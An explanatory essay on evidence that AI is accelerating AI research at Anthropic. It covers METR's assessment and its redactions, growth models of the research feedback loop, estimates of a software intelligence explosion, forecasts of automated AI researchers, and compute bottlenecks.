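The newer internal models kept gaining quickly, which made a lasting change more plausible. The estimate was about 1.7 in a recent Anthropic system card for its Haiku model, and including the newer models raised it to about 1.9. But this evidence comes from only three models over a few months, and Anthropic supplied their scores. If the next few models improved more slowly, the case for a single jump would become stronger again.

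The unreleased models also show why public launches are a poor guide to the feedback loop. In October, the strongest system helping Anthropic's researchers wasn't available to customers, so an outsider who judged that help by the latest public Claude would have been judging an older tool.

### Could more training compute explain it?

Developers have increased training compute quickly for years, and larger training runs generally produce better models. Steady growth in compute was already part of the earlier rate of progress, so compute can explain an acceleration only if it began growing faster.

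Suppose Anthropic's models had been gaining 10 points a year, 5 from quadrupling training compute every year and 5 from better methods. If compute keeps quadrupling, it will keep adding 5 points a year. If better methods still added 5 points, compute would have to add 15 to bring the total to 20, three times as many as before. That would require compute to grow by a factor of 4³, or 64, every year.

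METR had Anthropic's compute figures for the different areas of training, and its full analysis estimated how much compute, data and algorithmic progress each contributed. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The figures aren't public, but a jump from fourfold to anything like 64-fold growth would be hard to miss in a company's own records. A smaller acceleration would be harder to distinguish from the effect of faster compute growth. In the same example, compute growth would only have to rise from fourfold to about ninefold to explain an increase from 10 to 13 points a year.

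If training compute contributed no more than before, other sources of progress must have sped up by more than overall progress did. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, algorithmic progress probably makes up around 60 or 80 per cent of overall AI progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more data. If the rest stayed the same, algorithmic progress would have to run at between 2.25 and 2.7 times its old rate to double the overall rate. METR considers an acceleration of this size surprising in itself, because new ideas get harder to find and progress has depended heavily on growing compute.

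It also surprised people who followed the subject closely. *My picture of the present in AI*, written earlier in 2026, estimated that engineering had sped up by a factor of 1.6, but overall progress by only about 1.15 or 1.2. thezvi says that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either, so METR is unlikely to have found a doubling because it expected one.

### How much of it is due to AI?

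Excluding training compute, the remaining causes include more staff, a few unusually good human ideas, more compute for experiments and the use of AI in research. METR estimates that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent, but calls this a guess with substantial uncertainty. If the pace had exactly doubled and the causes simply added up, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

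Part of the evidence is a plausible account of how AI helps. One researcher told METR that writing the code for a new idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never got done. With AI's help, staff now test many more ideas. Testing more ideas should produce more good ones, though probably not proportionally more, since researchers were presumably skipping the least promising ideas before.

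Another researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports both remarks and adds that Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR had the headcount figures, so unlike readers, it could check the hiring explanation.

METR found the interviews and surveys consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, but this is weak support because the surveys are also consistent with many other figures. The staff's estimate that AI made them about 12 times as productive came from informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. In the Cobb-Douglas case used earlier for the lawyer, a twelvefold gain in researchers' output doubles the pace of progress if their work has a weight of about 0.28 (12^0.28 ≈ 2). With a weight of 0.5, the same gain would make progress about 3.5 times as fast.

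The cause also seems to have changed over the year. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, so its guess of 80 per cent applies to October 2026 and not to the whole period since the acceleration began. Anthropic gave a similar account of Mythos Preview, the model behind the largest public jump. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as saying that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". Anthropic had interviewed the people involved but kept the details of the advance secret.

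This makes it harder to establish how much AI contributed to the later models. If human ideas produced the jump in spring, researchers might have kept making gains through the summer by refining those ideas. Models 2, 3 and 4 would then have improved quickly even with little help from AI. METR had access to records of who had contributed what, which should have helped it judge this, but outsiders cannot check its answer.

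Staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people. METR believed that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Staff also described "signs of life" in autonomous work, and METR expects such work to play a larger role soon.

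A company can therefore roughly double its pace while people still make the decisive contributions. This matters for the fourth link in the argument because critics who accept only the full replacement of researchers as evidence that AI speeds up research could miss a large effect. But the finding does not support the popular claim that Claude builds the next Claude by itself.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

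METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any information that wasn't already public, and METR could say that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them.

METR says the public now has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, describes other researchers' reactions in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Some, including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, were sceptical. One of their objections was that the published report lacked empirical rigour, and Ball attributes much of this to the redactions.

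Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he argued that an explanation of exactly what is driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. He said he thinks Anthropic got this trade-off right, though the company is still weighing it.

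The argument is reasonable, since if a way of using agents doubles one laboratory's pace, publishing it could well double everyone's. But the deletions also protect Anthropic from its competitors, and outsiders can't tell how many were needed for safety alone. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, which gave it further reasons to care about what was published. Those reasons conflicted, since evidence of rapid progress might attract investors but also alarm regulators.

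thezvi takes METR to be implying that the hidden case is stronger than the public one, and thinks Congress should demand the full report. METR's own description is more cautious. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. The full report might therefore make some readers more confident in the doubling and others less.

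### Which tasks, and who chose them?

METR's conclusion covers "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The AECI consists of such tasks. Anthropic's models could improve twice as fast at them while improving more slowly at deciding what to research or what a client needs. METR lists this possibility among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration.

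It also gives reasons why the AECI may have underestimated progress. The AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects, and a few growth rates appeared to have increased again recently. The index could be wrong in either direction, but its focus on gradable tasks is easier to verify than a gap between its scores and real-world effects.

Ball draws a different conclusion from the phrase "well-specified", because somebody has to specify the work. He distinguishes weak recursion, in which a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself, from strong recursion, in which it autonomously plans and carries out the development of its successor. Weak recursion occurred when iron tools helped to make more iron and when railways carried the materials for new railways. In Hyperdimensional, he calls METR's study "undeniably good evidence" of weak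 recursion but sees almost no evidence of strong recursion, since he suspects that people mostly set the tasks.

METR's finding on autonomous contributions supports Ball. Weak recursion corresponds to the loosest of the three meanings of recursive self-improvement, and strong recursion is close to the full automation of AI R&D. But Ball's examples don't show that weak recursion is always gradual, and he accepts that it could increase AI capabilities faster over the next year or so than anyone has yet seen. He also gives no evidence that railways doubled the rate at which engineers improved railways within a year.

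His second objection is that, although METR excluded faster growth in training compute, agents that write code, design experiments and analyse results also need compute to run. Every leading laboratory has increased this kind of compute enormously since METR's baseline period. Ball says other critics observed that spending on compute seems to be driving Anthropic's progress and is growing even faster than Anthropic's capabilities.

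This objection doesn't really conflict with METR's conclusion. If Anthropic spends ten times as much on running Claude and gets ten times as much research assistance, then both AI and the extra compute have sped up the research, just as a firm that hires more engineers gets more done because of both the engineers and the money it spends on them. The objection matters more for the future, because if the acceleration requires ever more compute, it depends on how long Anthropic can keep paying for it.

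More compute for experiments would be a more direct rival explanation. A laboratory that could run twice as many experiments might progress faster even if people had designed all of them. METR's published statement of confidence mentions only training compute, so its public conclusions don't establish how much of the acceleration came from Anthropic having the compute to run more experiments.

### What the public trends show

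Public data also show an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI looked for changes of pace in four measures of capability. On three of them, two separate straight lines fit the data best, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the ordinary models. The fourth measure, based on a benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration.

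Several other curves fitted each measure well, so the size of the change is uncertain. The most likely cause is that companies began to train models with much more reinforcement learning, at about the same time as they let models use more compute to think. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's measure of task length, attributes the faster progress of 2024 and 2025 to this increase in reinforcement learning. If time horizons doubled every 3.5 months for two years, they would end up about ten times longer than they would otherwise have been.

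AI can hardly have caused that acceleration by doing research, because it wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code before February 2025. A good human idea can evidently speed up progress a lot, which is a reason for caution in crediting AI with the next speed-up. But METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so it already includes part of the period when reasoning models were improving quickly. The doubling is relative to that faster pace, unless Anthropic benefited from reasoning models late.

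Time horizons can't yet confirm a second acceleration. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Doubling in two months would be extraordinarily fast, but the wide confidence interval for Opus 4.6 included the estimate for GPT-5.2, so the data were also compatible with no improvement. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

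The reaction to Mythos Preview was similar. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus cited a graph by the writer Ramez Naam that showed Mythos close to the existing trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That was a fair objection to inferring a break in the trend from one model. It is a weaker objection to METR's estimate, which includes later models that neither Marcus nor Naam could have seen.

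Revenue is another indicator, since customers pay for what models can do. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. But this could have happened without any company's growth speeding up. OpenAI had been growing by 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic by 10, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

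In November, Naam made a broader criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmarks and the forecasts based on them greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google on the tasks that staff give to agents. The length of task that OpenAI's agents could handle with an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasters had projected from METR's chart.

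His evidence is valuable because it comes from ordinary work rather than tests that a computer can mark. It is better evidence of how capable AI is than of whether progress has accelerated, because AI can fall short of an ambitious forecast and still be improving faster than before. According to OpenAI's figures, its agents completed a larger share of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help in October than of two-to-four-hour tasks in March. If researchers were still giving them tasks of similar difficulty, the length of task they could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months.

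Naam also has little to say about Anthropic, the company METR studied, because it hasn't published comparable data. The two sides' evidence therefore barely overlaps, since METR's is a measured acceleration on benchmarks at Anthropic and Naam's is slower-than-forecast progress on real tasks at two other laboratories. If Anthropic published its agents' success rates on real research tasks over the past two years, that would do more to settle the disagreement than another benchmark result.

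Counting discoveries would avoid some of the problems with both kinds of evidence. In an August 2026 analysis in METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to examine whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. Algorithms are the most relevant of the three fields here, because an AI that helps find better ones could also improve the next model, while one that finds more software flaws or proves more theorems may just be a better product.

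### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Whether the pace of progress has doubled also matters under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the version in force since July 2026 sets two conditions for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to AI R&D, and the doubling must be plausibly attributable to AI automating that work rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

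In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. By August, Anthropic's public risk report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

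The estimate was 0.03 below Anthropic's threshold, a meaningless difference when the plausible values run from 1.3 to 3. The difference mattered only because Anthropic had set the threshold at exactly 2, which made it possible to report the estimate as safely below it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the main assessment, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

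Anthropic's public position changed over the autumn. According to thezvi, its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. In early November, a few days before METR's assessment, it told prospective investors in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already met the policy's threshold. METR's central estimate of a doubling, mostly due to AI, appears to satisfy both conditions. The choice of baseline could still make a difference. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR used the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when Anthropic's progress may have been slow. If progress had been 25% faster in an earlier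 period than in METR's baseline, a doubling by METR's measure would be only a 1.6-fold increase by the policy's.

The answer also depends on how much of the doubling must come from AI. If AI supplies 80 per cent of the increase, it has raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate by itself. That falls short if the policy requires AI alone to double the pace, but not if AI only has to be the main cause. However, Anthropic also meets the threshold if it expects to reach the required pace, so a company that believes it may do so "imminently" is already close to the threshold. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and of where it stands under the policy.

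## Can AI progress sustain its own acceleration?

A laboratory whose pace has doubled might stay at the new pace, fall back towards the old one or keep getting faster. Each improvement makes AI more useful in research, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next improvement takes more work. With staff and compute held constant, progress keeps speeding up only if AI's usefulness grows fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty.

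### When ideas get harder to find

Economists usually start this comparison from a growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI, how much algorithms improve in a year depends on the number of researchers and on how efficient the algorithms already are. Higher efficiency can speed up further improvement, because researchers build on earlier work, or slow it, because they have already found the easiest improvements.

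An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. Here the input is existing efficiency and the output is the yearly improvement in efficiency. If other inputs stay fixed, an elasticity of 1 keeps percentage growth constant, because doubling efficiency also doubles the yearly improvement. Growth speeds up if the elasticity is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The table shows what happens at a laboratory that adds no staff and takes 12 months to double its efficiency for the first time.

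| Elasticity | Months for each successive doubling | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | fades |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | stays steady |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | accelerates |

In the last row, the times add up to less than 41 months no matter how many doublings there are, so efficiency would become infinite on a definite date. This is an intelligence explosion in the sense used in growth models, though in practice something would stop it before that date.

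Accelerating growth has happened before. Forethought, a research organisation, gives the example of the human population, which took 1,100 years to double from about 200 million, then 660, 140, 60 and 40 years for the next four doublings. More people could farm more land and think of better ways to farm it. Population growth has slowed since the 1960s, so acceleration that lasts for centuries can still end.

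Research usually fits the first row. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary, Bloom and colleagues (2020) found elasticities well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which have kept growing steadily only by hiring more and more researchers. Studies of software and AI algorithms find the same, as long as they leave out AI's own contribution to research.

### The loop from algorithms back to algorithms

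AI adds a second effect, which Cunningham and colleagues call the core feedback loop. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same training compute, and that model helps researchers find further improvements. They measure the loop by multiplying the elasticities of its steps. If 1 per cent more efficiency gave 2 per cent more capability, and each extra 1 per cent of capability added 0.2 per cent to the yearly improvement, the loop would contribute 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Adding a direct elasticity of 0.5 would give a total of 0.9, just below the dividing line.

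They then rearrange the condition into three quantities that researchers can try to estimate. Progress in algorithms is self-sustaining if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1.

In symbols, with A for algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ for its yearly improvement, R for research effort and C for capability, and with ε(X,Y) for the elasticity of X with respect to Y, this is

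[ε(Ȧ,R) / (1 − ε(Ȧ,A))] × ε(R,C) × ε(C,A) > 1.

Research effort combines human researchers, AI agents and the compute for experiments. The return to research already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, through the term 1 − ε(Ȧ,A). The strength of the loop is the product of the three quantities. When it is exactly 1, each doubling of efficiency improves the models just enough for the next doubling to take the same time.

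### The calibration

When progress is steady, the return to research equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to have roughly tripled every year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

They measure capability in ECI points. Across models, the score rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of 2.7 (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale), or about 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that doubling efficiency raises the score as much as doubling compute, so they also use 6.5 points for a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.

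The loop therefore reaches 1 only if each ECI point raises research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so if Anthropic had met this condition, switching to Opus 4.8 would have made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

Nobody has measured how much one point raises engineers' productivity, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from the past. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, no study had conclusively shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9 per cent a point.

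The strength of the loop is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56. If efficiency doubled, the better models would multiply research effort by about 1.5, but research effort would have to double to maintain the pace of progress. Without growth in staff or compute, progress would slow over time. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not sustaining its own acceleration now, but that the loop appears to be getting stronger.

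### How other inputs change the answer

In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The table applies the same formula to other plausible inputs. Apart from the first row, the results are simple arithmetic and do not come from the paper.

| Change to the inputs | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Staff overestimated their uplift, and the true figure is 2.7 | 0.40 |
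| Uplift of 12, as staff reported in autumn, over 26 points | 0.62 |
| Uplift affects only a third of research effort | 0.19 |
| Research effort grew fivefold a year | 0.38 |
| All of the fourfold uplift came in the last 8 points | 1.13 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year | 1.18 |

The formula uses the logarithm of uplift, so a much larger uplift figure strengthens the loop only modestly. Even a twelvefold uplift would leave the loop well below 1 if models had gained another ten points by the time staff reported it. A bigger problem is that uplift describes people's own work, while research effort also includes compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If AI multiplies only that third, the loop is much weaker.

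The timing of the uplift could reverse the conclusion. The 9 per cent is an average over 16 points, but whether progress is self-sustaining now depends on what the latest point was worth. METR's trials found that AI slowed programmers down in early 2025 and perhaps gave them a small speed-up later that year, so most of the uplift probably came towards the end. If it all came in the last eight points, each was worth 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. But if the total uplift was 2.7, the loop would be at 0.81 even with all of it in those eight points, which is too low for progress to sustain itself.

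The other result above 1 is easier to doubt, although it rests on a published estimate. Cunningham and colleagues list widely differing estimates of algorithmic progress, and this result uses the highest, which is tenfold a year. At 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain, tenfold growth in efficiency would add about 15 points a year, and the usual four- to fivefold growth in training compute would add another 9 or 10. But before October 2025, Anthropic's models gained only about 15 points a year in total on the company's version of the index, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on METR's findings. Tenfold growth would fit that total if each 2.7-fold gain added about 4 points instead of 6.5, and the loop's strength would then be about 0.73.

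The weakest input is therefore how research effort responds to capability. The METR note also says that the most uncertain relationship in the paper is how better models affect the rate of algorithmic progress. It adds that it cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating this response from laboratories' spending. An older study implies that a model one ECI point better is worth 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the old one. If a laboratory divides its research budget sensibly, the response equals that percentage multiplied by the share of the budget spent on running AI. At 30 per cent, a laboratory would reach the threshold by spending about half its research budget on running AI. At 15 per cent, it would fall just short even if it spent the whole budget that way.

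No company publishes that share, but it is probably rising quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1 per cent or less, since it can't exceed 100 per cent. If laboratories continue to shift their budgets from salaries to agents, the loop could get stronger without any change in how useful each better model is.

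### A doubled pace with a loop below 1

METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled is consistent with a loop strength of 0.56. Suppose growth in staff and compute alone would add 10 points a year. With a loop strength of 0.5, better models help researchers add 5 more points, those lead to another 2.5, and so on, for a total of 20. The pace has doubled, but it still depends entirely on the growth in staff and compute that supplies the first 10 points.

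A feedback loop of constant strength s eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − s). A strength of 0.56 gives a factor of 2.3, which is close to METR's estimate, though both figures are too rough for the agreement to mean much. If AI caused all of the acceleration, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to strengths between 0.23 and 0.67.

That calculation assumes the pace has settled. A laboratory whose loop is stronger than 1 also passes through a doubled pace as it accelerates, so a single measurement of the pace doesn't show whether the loop is above or below 1. Holding staff and compute fixed would show this, because progress would then slow down if the loop were below 1 and speed up if it were above. No leading laboratory is likely to try this voluntarily while its competitors expand.

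Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates speed from feedback in a similar way. He defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for diseases:

R = χa / σ.

Here a is how much a small gain in AI capability could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that productivity increase that remains after testing, review and deployment, and σ is how quickly research gets harder. If the gain could raise productivity by 3 per cent, half of that remains and research becomes 2 per cent harder, then R is 0.75 and the effect shrinks with each new generation of models. In his basic version, adding researchers or compute speeds up progress but doesn't change R, so the speed of progress alone doesn't show whether R is above 1.

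An R above 1 may also be hard to notice at first. With an R of 1.5 and six months between generations, the effect of a gain grows by at most 50% every six months, so it takes at least ten months to double. By then, research may have become hard enough to bring R back below 1.

Burtsev also shows that measuring one laboratory may not be enough, because laboratories copy one another's ideas and use one another's tools. If each of two equal laboratories passes on 0.7 of a gain to its own next generation and 0.4 to the other's, the number for the pair is 1.1, so together they would sustain an acceleration that neither would sustain alone.

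### Full automation

The loop could get much stronger if AI did all the research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that AI could improve a great deal through better software on existing chips. This responds to sceptics of an intelligence explosion, who often say that AI would still have to wait for better chips, which take years to design and manufacture.

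Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate how far this could go. Their scenario starts when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. They assume that compute stays fixed from then on, and that the company never pauses for people to catch up or check that the new systems are safe. Making the software twice as good is equivalent to having twice as many researchers, so every improvement enlarges the workforce that looks for the next one.

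The return to software research, r, then decides whether progress speeds up or slows down. It is defined as

r = λα / β,

where λ is lower the more researchers duplicate one another's work, α is the weight of thinking relative to experiments, and β is how quickly improvements get harder to find. Each doubling of software takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the one before. Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1, which is the same kind of threshold as in the calibration. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop today, while people do much of the work, and Davidson and Houlden estimate it for a time when they do none.

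Even with r below 1, full automation could bring a large burst of progress. Suppose software normally doubles in quality every eight months and automation makes research eight times as fast, so that the first doubling takes a month. With λα at 0.3, each doubling then takes 9 per cent longer than the last if r is 0.7, and 3 per cent less time if r is 1.2.

| | Doublings in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
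|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| After automation, r = 0.7 | 8.4 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| After automation, r = 1.2 | 15 | 34 | no limit by month 30 |

With an r of 0.7, progress slows from the first month, but the first year still brings more than five years' worth of software improvement. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of AI progress, so this equals nearly three years of overall progress at the old rate. The blog post *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* reports a similar figure of 3.5 years, which another author got from this kind of model with an r of 0.7. Showing that r is below 1 therefore rules out a runaway, but not a year in which AI changes more than it did in the previous two or three.

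The burst might also look smaller to people living through it, because automation will arrive in stages. If AI has already doubled the pace of research before the last stage, that stage will speed it up by much less than a factor of eight. Partly automated laboratories will also have found many of the easier improvements by then.

Davidson and Houlden treat their inputs as uncertain. Their range for the initial speed-up in software progress is 2 to 32 times the 2020–2024 pace, with a median of 8. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* reaches a higher figure by comparing three imaginary companies with the same total computing budget. The first has to spend it in about a week, the second has a year, and the third has 50 years and a much larger staff of the world's best researchers. It argues that if the second would achieve at least ten times as much as the first, the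 third should have a similar advantage over the second, with a best guess of about 20 times. But the advantage of extra time may shrink, because a team that has already spent a year on a problem has tried its best ideas.

Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a median of 1.2. They also assume that software can improve by a factor of between a million and 10 million billion (10^6 to 10^16) before it reaches its physical limits. That range involves a lot of guesswork. They estimate that an AI of this kind could become about 10,000 times more efficient to train before it matched the efficiency of human learning, and then add possible gains beyond that.

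They find about a 60 per cent chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that at least ten would. These percentages depend on the ranges. On the logarithmic scale they use, 58 per cent of the range for r lies above 1. If the range had stopped at 2 instead of 3.6, only 43 per cent would lie above 1. They say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers, but they conclude more broadly that progress over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast, could possibly be more than 10 times as fast, and will not be 30 times as fast without a radically different approach to AI.

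Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are more skeptical than Davidson and Houlden, and doubt that such a burst would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom found it plausible in 2014 that AI could go from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks, much faster than Davidson and Houlden expect.

### When could AI research be automated?

Automating AI research would not necessarily accelerate it. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast, which Cunningham and colleagues quote, is about what such a system could do. A laboratory might still keep its researchers, and the successor might be only slightly better.

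In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, put the chance at 8 per cent. Capability scores rise roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so if METR's later estimate is right, Anthropic was about halfway to such a tripling little more than a year after the study.

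The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027, has revised its forecasts several times. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He uses the term for an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's next update made only slight changes.

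METR's report then changed the group's forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone had made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast, five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of reaching that pace by November below 4 per cent. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development much. They define it roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

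Most of Lifland and colleagues' simpler methods do not need progress to accelerate further. If AI's research judgement keeps rising at its recent rate, a superhuman researcher arrives before the end of 2027. Extending the trend in staff estimates of uplift gives mid-2028. Another method uses the quantity missing from the calibration. Lifland and colleagues argue that each ECI point must recently have added more to research speed than the one before, and extending that trend gives July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was helping a year ago.

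The authors got their earliest date, February 2027, by keeping only the runs of their full model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November. This is a weak basis because the model had assigned such a speed-up a very low probability, and the authors couldn't settle on why the model was wrong. When they also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the model gave a later date. All the forecasts also depend on METR's estimate for one company, and most of the evidence for that estimate is secret.

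Naam thinks the group's forecasts, among others, exaggerate what AI can do in real research. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees about the direction of change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. If nobody slows development down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

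## What could hold the feedback loop back?

An automated researcher would still need computers to test its ideas. As other inputs run short, the feedback loop can weaken even while the AI gets better. Cunningham and colleagues point out that progress could accelerate itself for a time and then stop doing so, producing a growth spurt rather than an explosion. Researchers have proposed several limits, including compute, data, the supply of easy ideas and human judgement.

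### Compute for experiments

Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs and 90 per cent for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite this estimate and add that other researchers found similar ratios at Chinese companies. "Experiments" here means any training that didn't directly shape a released model, including abandoned full-sized runs. The split suggests that companies value experiments highly, but we can't tell from it what would happen if a laboratory had ten times as many researchers and no more chips.

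How much a shortage of compute would slow the feedback loop depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. More researchers could make up for scarce compute by designing experiments more carefully and dropping weak ideas early. Or they could end up waiting for chips, because they eventually have to test their ideas at scale. The table shows how much research effort would grow if compute stayed fixed and researchers and compute mattered equally at the start.

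| σ | Twice the researchers | Ten times the researchers | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | no gain | no gain | no gain |
| 0.5 | 1.33 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 1.39 times | 2.7 times | 16 times |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.41 times | 3.2 times | no limit |
| 2.58 | 1.47 times | 4.6 times | no limit |

If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling no matter how many automated researchers a company runs. Progress could then explode only if better algorithms made the next ones so much easier to find that a fixed human staff would have caused an explosion without automation. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider this fairly implausible.

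They estimated σ from 27 observations of the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024, one for each company and year. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily substitute compute for employees will use much more compute per employee. In the first version of their model, σ is 2.58, which makes compute and employees strong substitutes. In the second version, researchers need to run a number of experiments close in size to the largest current models, and σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that compute and employees are needed in fixed proportions.

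The two versions disagree because the first uses the price of compute and the second uses the price of an experiment at the largest scale. If the price of a calculation falls to a tenth while the largest training runs become 100 times bigger, compute becomes ten times cheaper, but an experiment at the largest scale becomes ten times more expensive. The companies spent a growing share of their money on compute over this period. In the first version, they were buying more of something that had become cheap, as people do with a good substitute. The second version implies that they spent more because the price had risen and they couldn't manage without it.

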